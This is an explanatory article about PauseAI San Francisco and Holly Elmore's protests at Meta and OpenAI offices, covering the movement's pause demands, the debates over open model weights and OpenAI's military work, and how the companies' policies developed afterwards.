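# PauseAI San Francisco and its protests at AI company offices

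## The group, its demands and why it protests

PauseAI San Francisco is the Bay Area group of PauseAI, a movement that asks governments to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until its makers can show that it is safe. Since 2023 its volunteers have protested outside the offices of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They first belonged to the international network of Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, and later to PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore founded and directs. Elmore and most of the other leaders fear above all that AI could cause human extinction. The wider membership is more mixed, and includes artists who object to the use of their work, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, and some climate activists.

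### The open letter and the first picket

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large technological risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the labs carried on. Meindertsma, who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The letter inspired the group's name, according to the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The institute has since become the global organisation's largest single funder.

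San Francisco had its first protest in May 2023. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to protest at OpenAI's headquarters at 3180 18th Street for three days, starting at 1 p.m. on 20 May. The organisers wanted to raise awareness of uncontrolled AI development and to get an international AI safety summit. They said they had "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and thought that its lead put it in the perfect position to support a pause.

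It is unclear who called the picket, because the organisers described themselves only as "a group of people who are concerned about AI safety". PauseAI later adopted it, including it in a list of past protests without the "not officially PauseAI" label given to some other events. The list gives no turnout. A press report of 24 May credited PauseAI with a protest in front of OpenAI's offices, so some people probably turned up, but it is unclear whether anyone stayed for three days.

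The organisers also billed the picket as the first protest in history to address AI safety. But PauseAI (2023) had called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for noon on 19 May, the day before the picket, and if it went ahead as planned, it was earlier. Goldman and PauseAI's own *About Us* both name a different protest as the first, the one outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May. The likeliest explanation is that Brussels was the first protest by Meindertsma's own circle, and that sympathisers in London and San Francisco had already adopted the slogan. PauseAI was hardly an organisation yet, and its server on Discord, a chat platform, had about 140 members.

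### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she spent 2014 to 2020 organising for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. She then researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says that after the open letter she saw a way to help that nobody was trying. She lives in Berkeley, across the bay from the companies she protests against.

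For most of 2023, Holly Elmore had no organisation behind her. Her post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* says that donors gave her sums of about $400 to $10,000, enough to quit her job, and that she received a grant as an individual from Lightspeed, a funding programme. That autumn, a forum moderator, jacobjacob, still introduced her as "an independent AI Pause organizer" in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. PauseAI lists the September protest she attended at Meta as unofficial.

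PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. Within three weeks, its lead organiser was speaking to reporters outside OpenAI, as VentureBeat reported in *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. The global PauseAI organisation still lists PauseAI US among its national chapters, but the two are legally separate. Writing for the global organisation, da Rui and Fournes stress that the American one has "a different leadership team and approach".

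Money has been tight for much of the time since. Elmore first raised grants through Manifund, a charity that lent the new group its tax-exempt status. In late 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had made her several smaller grants, gave nothing in its main round, and PauseAI US was fully funded only to the end of the year. One supporter gave $90,000 in response to her appeal. She planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries and between $7,500 and $15,000 on events, so protests cost little beyond staff wages. She also said that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, would not support her "for political reasons". The Future of Life Institute has since given the group $200,000, a grant it announced in *PauseAI US* (2026).

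In San Francisco, Elmore has been both chief organiser and main spokesperson, and in early 2024 she was still handling the press almost alone. Felix De Simone, the organising director, lobbies Congress from Washington, and Lee Green joined in 2024 to run operations. Local groups depend on volunteers. According to PauseAI US's *Local Group Leader*, a group leader spends 5 to 15 hours a week recruiting people, planning protests and keeping in touch with the national office. PauseAI US now counts San Francisco among more than 50 local groups in 25 states, and it also reports 194 meetings with lawmakers.

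### The demands

The global movement spells out what it wants in a written proposal. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign, with these main terms:

- An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear programmes, approves each deployment of a model and each training run above a certain size.
- Nobody trains a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed.
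- Nobody deploys a model that has dangerous capabilities, and independent testers check for them.
- Even safe systems of this power go ahead only under strong democratic control, because a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to hold.

A system counts as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4. The ban excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. In 2023 this threshold was at the level of the most advanced systems. The leading companies have since gone far past it, so the treaty would now stop practically all of their main work. The agency's approval would be required from a much lower threshold, for which PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters.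 GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

Nobody can currently guarantee that such a system is safe. PauseAI thinks researchers may never learn to make AI reliably do what people intend, and accepts that the ban would then be permanent. Enforcement would depend on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. Inspectors could track the chips, visit data centres and monitor energy use. But training gets cheaper every year, and for when a home computer is enough, PauseAI suggests limits on publishing more efficient algorithms, and perhaps on better hardware. The proposal is least developed on democratic control and names no institution that would exercise it.

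PauseAI US makes a similar proposal without the figures. It says "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe", and calls for regulation of the necessary chips, a pause on training above some threshold of computing power, and international cooperation. In a recruiting notice, *TEXAS local group leader*, it sets a higher limit, calling for a treaty to ban "superhuman AI" along with federal safety testing, protection for whistleblowers and ambitious state standards. Halting at GPT-4 is quite a different policy from halting short of superhuman AI, but an organisation that wants to gather everyone with a reason to slow down can benefit from not choosing between them.

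OpenAI and Anthropic could not grant most of these demands even if they wanted to. The global movement does not expect them to stop on their own. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that no company or country will pause alone, because whoever builds advanced AI first stands to gain too much money and power.

### What a protest is supposed to do

In a 2023 essay for effective altruists, Elmore argued that people worried about AI had tried only half of the available methods. They did technical research, advised governments and took jobs at AI companies, which she calls the inside game. Almost nobody played the outside game, which is to put pressure on institutions from the outside. Her model was the animal movement she had come from, where the Humane League negotiates welfare promises with food companies and also pickets them. A moderate promise is attractive to these companies because, if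 they refuse, more radical groups may do worse to them.

The argument for protesting is that many people hear AI could be catastrophic, see no one in the street and conclude that it can't be that serious. A protest removes that reason for calm. It also publicizes the idea of a pause, which people can understand without technical knowledge. Once people have heard of it, politicians can support it at less risk, and lesser measures such as licensing or mandatory tests begin to look moderate. (Elmore calls this moving the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable at a given time.) The companies may also adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image or stay on good terms with regulators. The burden of proof also shifts from critics, who had to show that a system was dangerous, to developers, who have to show that it is safe.

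PauseAI US says it can succeed without the treaty, and expects most of its effect to come from making more moderate rules possible. This is a sensible hedge, but it also makes the group's theory hard to refute, since almost any new AI rule could be counted as a result of its work.

The case for protesting relies mainly on the claim that the public already agrees with the group and only needs a way to show it. Elmore cited a poll from August 2023 in which 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI and 76% worried about extinction. About 58% backed a six-month pause. But people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue. In another survey from the period, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. Medicare scored just as low, and few politicians would conclude that voters don't care about Medicare, so these surveys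 don't establish how deeply Americans care about AI.

Elmore's protests each make two demands. The "big ask" is always to pause AI, and Elmore assumes that most onlookers will take away nothing else. The "small ask" is specific to each protest and gives journalists a reason to come. In February 2024, for example, she called on OpenAI to undo a change in its rules on military use. A topical demand is risky because the organisers have to get the facts of a fresh news story right, and companies and allies will check them.

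For the same reason, PauseAI regulates how protesters behave, since they must not frighten the onlookers they hope to win over. Participants commit to eight rules, which include renouncing physical and verbal aggression, treating police and bystanders with respect, obeying the law and reporting anyone who breaks the code. The last rule, "action over doom", is a promise to talk about solutions. The code gives a practical reason for banning violence, which it calls the quickest way to undermine the message. Elmore applies the rules strictly. She expelled two participants who pressed for illegal blockades, and they went on to found Stop AI.

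### Is it too early to ask?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on advanced AI for many years, shares much of the worry but did not want to sign the 2023 letter. In a podcast interview, he argued that a pause would improve safety most if it came late, when AI systems automate the research that improves them and a developer might have two months for work that needs two years. By then, he expected, the danger would be obvious and the political will much greater. He thought a pause today would use up that will for little benefit, and could backfire because the developers who care most about safety would stop while the rest gained ground. A demand for a pause was therefore "quite far down the list" of what he would ask of policymakers. He preferred more research on alignment, and governments able to supervise the companies.

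Part of this objection does not apply to PauseAI, which wants an international agreement because a unilateral pause would give others the lead. Shulman said in the interview that a binding agreement among the great powers would be different, and Elmore reports that he later told her his warning concerned unilateral pauses, but this leaves the question of timing unresolved.

Elmore calls saving up influence for the perfect moment "galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to work. She argues that nobody knows where the last safe point lies, and that a movement can't predict how many years it will need to win a majority. She also expects accidents to help her cause only if people already know the proposal when the accident happens. In her view, a movement's support grows when it is used. A sympathiser cited a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, that American presidents who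 get bills through Congress gain influence by doing so and pass more.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because presidents gain by winning, while a movement that asks for years and gets nothing might just as easily be ignored. Elmore's argument about preparation is stronger, because a treaty that nobody has drafted or argued for will not be ready when the emergency comes. Shulman's objection applies most to officials and insiders, who can get only a limited number of requests heard. It applies much less to volunteer protesters, who had no such access to lose. They could still irritate the people who have it, as several effective altruists told Elmore they feared.

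### The precedent of modified crops

In 2023, a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance studied Europe's fight over genetically modified (GM) crops for evidence on whether protest can stop a technology. The researcher, who disclosed having joined several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six historians, then spent another 10 hours on social movement research to draw lessons for AI. The GM case resembled AI in some ways, since it involved a lucrative new technology backed by powerful firms and no disaster that protesters could point to.

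The protesters against genetically modified (GM) food won quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. All the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, and the EU in effect approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002. The protesters apparently achieved this without mass marches. Small groups got into the papers with stunts, such as occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes.

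Opponents of GM food in Europe had help that PauseAI lacks. The mad cow disease scandal of 1996 and the news of the cloned sheep Dolly in early 1997 had nothing to do with GM food, but they made people distrust what scientists and ministers said about it. Green parties sat in several governments, and individual countries could act alone and then block decisions at the European level. For AI, the author found a worried public and generous press coverage of small protests, but judged that these were outweighed by the lack of politicians willing to back a pause, which looked unlikely in the short run. The author also thought the AI lobby was weaker than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, but that hopeful finding is now outdated, as it dates from when investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion.

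A single successful case can't show how much of the result was due to the protesters and how much to the luck of the mad cow scandal. The same crops also spread over more than 70 million hectares in the United States, whose government PauseAI US has to persuade. Elmore has only partly followed the project's advice on tactics. The project recommended talking about injustice more than risk, looking for allies among artists, and leaving chip factories alone. It also suggested that protesters consider disrupting prominent AI events. The historians favoured such disruption, but the published research was divided, and the author warned that confrontation could drive away the movement's friends inside the labs.

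## The 2023 protests: Meta's open models and the October protest day

Four months after the picket at OpenAI, Elmore led a protest against Meta, which was behind its competitors in AI development. Protesters met outside the company's San Francisco office at 250 Howard Street at 4 p.m. on Friday 29 September 2023. They objected to Meta giving away its AI models.

### What Meta had released

In February 2023 Meta gave AI researchers access to a family of language models called LLaMA, including their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone leaked the weights online within weeks, according to beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, an extract from a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Developers outside research adopted LLaMA because it was free and state of the art, according to Fortune (2024). In July Meta made its successor,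 Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). OpenAI and Google did not release their weights and let customers use their models only through an API, a connection to the company's computers.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter what users type and what the model answers, and it can correct the model or switch it off if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't delete those copies. Elmore called this "irreversible proliferation".

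Published weights also make safety training easy to remove. Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only makes small further adjustments to the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. With Llama 2 this wasn't even necessary, because Meta had also published a base version with no safety training, according to the protest's press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). Elmore learned about the base version from a reader of her announcement.

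### The protest at Meta

In her call to the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) demanded that Meta stop publishing model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for any harm its systems caused. She did not demand a pause, though all her later protests included that demand.

The press notice attributed the event to "concerned citizens" but named Elmore as the organiser, as did Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group that was paying for billboards supporting a pause. PauseAI lists the event as unofficial, so it was Elmore's own protest.

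Because the protest did not call for a pause, people who did not want one could also take part. Matthew Barnett planned to come even though he described himself as "vaguely against" stopping AI development at that point. He did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet, but he expected later ones to help terrorists, and thought a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the benefits of Meta's openness. Another effective altruist planned to come partly because some of their funding probably came indirectly from Meta, and they wanted to counteract the resulting bias.

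It is unclear how many people turned up. DailyAI mentioned only "a group of protestors". One of their banners read "Don't open source doomsday". Elmore had chosen the hour so that they could talk to employees on their way home, though a commenter warned her that his old employer had once advised staff to leave by a side door when protesters were out front. She told reporters that releasing weights was "a dangerous policy" and would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful. In the press notice she also criticised Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI. She did not want a "Wild West" in which good AI systems fight bad ones, and asked for regulation like that for medicines and aircraft, which ensures they are safe before they are sold.

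### The case for open models

Many AI researchers agreed with Meta. IEEE Spectrum reported the view that openness is the only way to ensure trust in AI, and several people defended it at a Princeton and Stanford workshop around the same time. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, argued that developers hold themselves to a higher standard when outsiders will inspect their work. She also thought that a larger, more varied community makes faster progress. Her example was PyTorch, a free software framework that much of the field uses to build models.

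Other speakers had no stake in Meta. Stella Biderman, who runs the research group EleutherAI, said that some developers, though not all, must be fully transparent because many questions that matter for policy can't be answered otherwise. Openness also lets in researchers from outside the usual institutions. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that people affected by a model have no meaningful recourse without openness. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had studied attacks that get past models' safety filters, concluded that closed models are not guaranteed to be more secure than open ones.

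The remaining argument is that if only a few companies hold the best models, they have power over everyone who depends on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has since made this his main argument. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) summarises his August 2026 essay, in which he warned that everyone will be worse off if a select few people, businesses or governments control superintelligence, or if AI itself does.

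Kolter's point reduces the difference between open and closed models, but a company that discovers misuse of a closed model can still cut off the user or withdraw the model. The comparison with open software is also imperfect. When outsiders find a flaw in a program, honest users install the repair, but a criminal who prefers the flawed version of a model can keep it. The argument about power is harder for the protesters to answer. If Meta had done what they asked and nothing else had changed, the strongest models would have stayed with OpenAI, Google and a few others. PauseAI answers that nobody should build such models yet, but the protesters at Meta did not ask for that.

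Some people who shared Elmore's fears thought she had picked the wrong company. One commenter wrote that three of the four major AI companies were racing towards godlike AI while talking about safety, whereas Meta dismissed the danger but was at least behind. Another feared that the public would see giving models away as generous, so protesting against it would make the developers of more advanced models look good by comparison.

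### "Fundamentally unsafe"

Elmore's call opened with the sentence "Meta’s frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe." Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who then worked at OpenAI, objected within a day. He wrote that the existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most AI safety people worried about, and that he expected the Llama releases so far to do more good than harm. He advised her to say clearly that she was protesting against the policy of releasing weights because of what future models could do. He warned that otherwise, in five or ten years, the movement might ask for laws to prevent extinction and be held responsible for a series of earlier false warnings.

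Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be worse. Ngo thought she was using one word for two very different claims, so that she could make the alarming one and defend the modest one. The press notice did mix the two claims. It included a statement by Peter Park, an MIT researcher, about violent content and nonconsensual pornography, alongside warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

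Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, defended her. He guessed that most people do not notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy, and hear only that the company's AI work is bad. In his experience, that message was enough to pressure a company, and precision mattered later, when campaigners negotiated or drafted laws. He also wanted to build a coalition with people who worried about present harms, such as the use of artists' work. Another supporter doubted that any social movement had ever been well calibrated, and suspected that alarmism had helped the climate movement.

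Johnston is probably right about passers-by, but Ngo was worried about reporters and policymakers, who keep records. DailyAI did quote the disputed sentence as the protest's rationale. By then Elmore's wording had moved closer to Ngo's. The headline of the press notice called *sharing model weights* fundamentally unsafe, and her remark to reporters was also about the policy.

Elmore's first version also accused Meta of free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community, since the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, did not accept the Llama models as meeting it. Ngo called this disingenuous because the protesters wanted Meta to be even less open. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compared it to protesters accusing a company of falsely claiming to cure cancer, then returning a week after the company promises to start curing it to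 complain that this is even worse. Elmore admitted that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it two days before the event.

### Meta's policy since then

Meta seems never to have answered the protesters directly. It continued to publish weights and did not seriously depart from that practice until April 2026, when it kept its new model Muse Spark largely for its own products, as Fortune (2026) reported. That August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*.

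Meta already had more capable models by the time it kept the promise. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models on 12 October and offered them through an API. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model whose weights anyone could download. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta to work on its most advanced AI, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

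Meta now holds back its best model, which is part of what Elmore asked for. Commercial motives probably explain much of the company's changes in policy. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen behind. Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta also gave it additional safety training and checked it against thresholds in the company's own safety framework. The thresholds come closer to the "responsible release" that Elmore demanded in 2023, although Meta sets them and judges whether it has met them. Her original objection still applies despite the training, because people who have the weights can retrain the model.

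### The international protest of 21 October

Even before the Meta protest, Elmore had found it harder than she expected to explain irreversible proliferation, including to people who knew the subject. She decided to focus her next few events on the pause, which people can support for many different reasons. The first was an official PauseAI event, an international protest on Saturday 21 October 2023. It took place eleven days before the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and researchers.

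The organisers gave different figures for the size of the October protest. On the eve of the protest, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, announced seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release from PauseAI (2023) listed protests in eight countries, leaving out Boston and adding Jerusalem and Berlin. An earlier list from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had also included Brussels and an unnamed place in Italy. Local volunteers were evidently joining and dropping out until the last moment, so Elmore's figure is the safest because it is the latest. The Ottawa protest was organised by a group called Align the World, not by PauseAI.

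The protesters had separate demands for three groups:

- Policymakers should not let companies build a superintelligence. Rules and limits on hardware should apply before training starts.
- Companies should say publicly that they support a pause in principle. If they had signed statements that AI could kill everyone, they should show that they would prefer not to build it if that were a viable option.
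- Guests at the summit should put safety before economic growth and "be the adult in the room".

PauseAI wanted to act before training for the same reason it had protested at Meta. It argued that once a capability exists, it is very hard to stop it from spreading. Its demand on companies was mild, since it did not ask any of them to stop alone.

Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, had already ruled out the main demand. PauseAI quoted him in its press release as saying that pausing AI development now "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting. Joep Meindertsma replied that he was glad Britain was taking the lead but saw too little urgency. He said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that by October 2023 their average prediction was 2026.

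The two men disagreed mainly about timing, as Shulman and Elmore did. By saying "now", Clifford left room for a later pause, while Meindertsma thought governments could not count on having time for one. The forecasts only partly support Meindertsma. The predicted date moved by 29 years in three years, which is a good reason to prepare early but also a reason to put little trust in the new date.

Elmore organised the San Francisco protest, where one participant counted about 30 to 40 people. The published announcements named only the city and referred readers to a Facebook page for the address. It is unclear who spoke. The participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past during its two hours. Perhaps a quarter of the groups that passed took a flyer, and drivers occasionally honked in support. The participant already knew about four in five of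 the protesters from the Bay Area's circles of effective altruists, rationalists (a related community devoted to clear reasoning) and AI safety researchers. The participant saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement, and thought the protest was valuable mainly because it might grow into something much larger.

Elmore was more satisfied. The protests at Meta and on 21 October had each cost around $2,000 apart from her own salary, and she expected photographs and video to reach far more people than had seen the protests in person. Most of the press coverage of the Meta protest had come in the two weeks after it. The participant objected that her figure ignored the protesters' time, which at $100 an hour brought the real cost to more than $10,000. Others replied that hardly anyone would otherwise have spent a Saturday afternoon earning that money, and one said he would have paid to be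 there because he felt stronger for stating his beliefs in public.

A reader also asked why the protesters wanted to limit the training of large models when halting chip improvements might work more reliably. Elmore answered that limits on training dealt most directly with new frontier models, and that the protest was aimed at governments that were about to discuss regulation. She wanted to campaign against hardware development later, although the study of the GM crop protests had advised against this. On 1 November, the first day of the summit, PauseAI (2023) took the same three sets of demands to Bletchley Park.

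## The 2024 protests at OpenAI: military work and the Seoul summit

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI. Elmore had planned the event about six weeks earlier as a general protest against the company. In January, OpenAI loosened its rules on military use and confirmed that it was working with the Pentagon, so she added a small demand about its military work. Reporters came, but people who shared her fears about AI began to argue over whether her announcement had misled the public.

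### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's usage policy sets the rules for customers of its public services, such as ChatGPT. Until 10 January 2024, it banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI rewrote the policy without announcing it. The new version still barred customers from harming people and from developing or using weapons, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later.

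Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles people could easily remember and apply. He said the ban on weapons and injury applied to the military too, but would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons. She considered that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

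On 16 January Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, described the Pentagon work in an interview at Davos. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), the company was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop open-source cybersecurity software and had held first talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju said the old wording was in effect a blanket ban on military use, which many people thought ruled out such projects.

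The cybersecurity work began before the new policy. OpenAI had joined DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2024), when the ban on military use was still in force. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with it.

### The protest of 12 February

The protesters met at OpenAI's headquarters at 4:30 p.m. on a Monday to reach employees on their way home. VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters. Elmore organised the protest with Sam Kirchner, who ran a group called No AGI and later co-founded Stop AI. PauseAI US has since said that it did most of the organising.

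Both groups wanted OpenAI to stop its work on AGI and its work for the military, and they urged its engineers to quit. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted an indefinite global pause, until AGI is safe. Kirchner opposed building AGI at all. He argued that even a safe AGI would do everything for everyone, and that people who find meaning in their work would lose that meaning. He called this the "psychological threat" and suggested that researchers look at whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in a computer, because it would keep human thought dominant.

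Proof of safety would satisfy Elmore but would not change Kirchner's position. This difference hardly mattered for a one-afternoon protest, because no company could offer such proof and the joint announcement included both arguments.

In that announcement, PauseAI (2024) demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. Its case for a pause relied partly on statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had said that developers should slow down if models were improving in ways "we don't fully understand", and in another interview had called predicting their capabilities a "fun guessing game" for his staff. PauseAI concluded that OpenAI did not understand how its models improved and, by Altman's standard, should slow down. This inference is slightly hasty, because a developer might understand fairly well why larger models get better and still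 fail to guess which new skills will appear, though OpenAI could hardly have claimed to understand either fully.

Elmore linked OpenAI's military work to the case for a pause through the question of trust. She told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but that in November the board turned out not to have that power. Now the company had rewritten its usage policy as well. She asked what such policies were for if they never stopped OpenAI from doing what it wanted, and concluded that AI companies need outside regulation. Her argument doesn't require military work to be bad, but it does require the old policy to have been a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, which her critics soon denied.

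The small ask succeeded in attracting reporters. PauseAI's collection of the protest coverage includes the headlines "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" and "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". Neither headline mentions the demand for a pause.

### The dispute over accuracy

Elmore's first announcement contained a serious mistake. It accused OpenAI of changing its charter, which sets out the company's mission and guiding principles, when OpenAI had changed only its usage policy. She had quoted the charter while drafting the press release, then began using the word for both documents, and her proofreaders missed it. When she noticed, she spent hours correcting every copy she could find, added a note about the error and told the protesters in their group chat, but she kept the demand about the Pentagon.

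Two smaller errors remained in the text. PauseAI misquoted the old policy by leaving out that the harm was physical, and it misquoted OpenAI's charter as defining AGI by "all" economically valuable work instead of "most".

Mikhail Samin, who took part in the protest, wrote the next day that even the corrected announcement was misleading. It stated that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client but left out what the work was, so most readers would think of weapons. He wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI's technology might be helping Israel's military, and that one of his housemates lost interest in going after learning the details. Samin proposed judging any public campaign by whether people become more willing to join as they learn more of the facts, and in this case they became less willing.

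His other objection concerned the policy itself, which governed what customers could do with a public service. He thought it had never prevented OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the Pentagon, even for weapons. If so, OpenAI had not abandoned an ethical boundary. Another critic made the same point using his own website as an example. Its terms forbid users to send too many automated requests, but he had made exceptions for search engines and did not think this broke a promise to anyone.

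OpenAI's statements weaken this objection, though it is right about what usage policies normally are. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed projects like the one with DARPA, and that the new text was meant to settle this. Makanju said much the same. So OpenAI treated the old wording as a possible obstacle to its projects, although it had joined the DARPA competition anyway.

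Elmore replied at first that the nature of the work was not the main issue for her. She thought cybersecurity was a first step toward other military work, and that people who don't want AI weapons had reason to object at that stage. She thought it made sense to ask OpenAI not to work with militaries, whichever document it had changed. She also said that an announcement has little room for detail, and that in other messages she had mentioned the remaining ban on weapons and asked how anyone could know that OpenAI wouldn't drop it next.

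She later conceded that she had probably been out of touch with how an uninformed reader would take her text. She wrote that she had thought about the issue for so long that it had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. The volunteers who checked the text also knew the subject too well to notice the problem. She said she should have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy once she knew that only the usage policy had changed. She blamed haste and denied that she had meant to create a false impression.

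Two commenters thought this difference mattered. One found the flyer significantly misleading and said that a newcomer who later learned the facts would probably stop listening to the organisation. But he declined to call it deceptive and suggested that Samin replace the word, because it implies intent and people can mislead others innocently or through carelessness. The other commenter objected that readers take a charge of deception as an attack on someone's character. Samin answered that a community can deceive even when none of its members sets out to, if some of them know that a message is misleading and nobody stops it. He had warned Elmore about the wording at the end of January, but she remembered his criticism as a request for more detail than the announcement had room for.

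After the correction, the announcement was accurate on its main point, but it still seems misleading because it didn't mention that the Pentagon work involved cybersecurity. Readers needed that fact most to judge the demand, and Bloomberg had published it four weeks earlier. VentureBeat repeated the omission when it reported that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, which drew on VentureBeat's article, did mention cybersecurity.

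The commenter who found the flyer misleading also gave a tactical reason for being careful. If the public decides that both sides are spinning the facts, most people will do nothing, which benefits whichever side already has more power.

The military demand also kept away at least one supporter. The critic with the website had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but skipped this one. He didn't believe that working with the military made human extinction more likely, and he didn't want his presence at a protest for a pause to count as support for whatever else was in the news. A topical demand can attract people who would never march about AGI, as this one did with the pro-Palestinian activists, but it can also put off people who joined to support a pause.

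### OpenAI's military work after the protest

OpenAI continued its Pentagon work. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that by October 2024 the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies, in the hope of winning defence business. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir had agreed to offer American defence and intelligence agencies AI services centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 for classified work. OpenAI still said that it prohibited the use of its technology for weapons.

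OpenAI took a much bigger step on 27 February 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. The Pentagon had insisted that AI companies make their models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI made its agreement hours after the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that it wanted to enforce them partly by technical means, such as running its models only in the cloud and keeping them off devices like autonomous weapons.

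Many of OpenAI's employees were angry about the agreement, as Gold described in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, and activists chalked questions about safeguards on the pavement outside its San Francisco offices. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement, Marx (2026) reported. On 3 March a crowd with "QuitGPT" signs picketed the headquarters, according to Local News Matters (2026). Their protest was about the contract rather than a pause in AI development.

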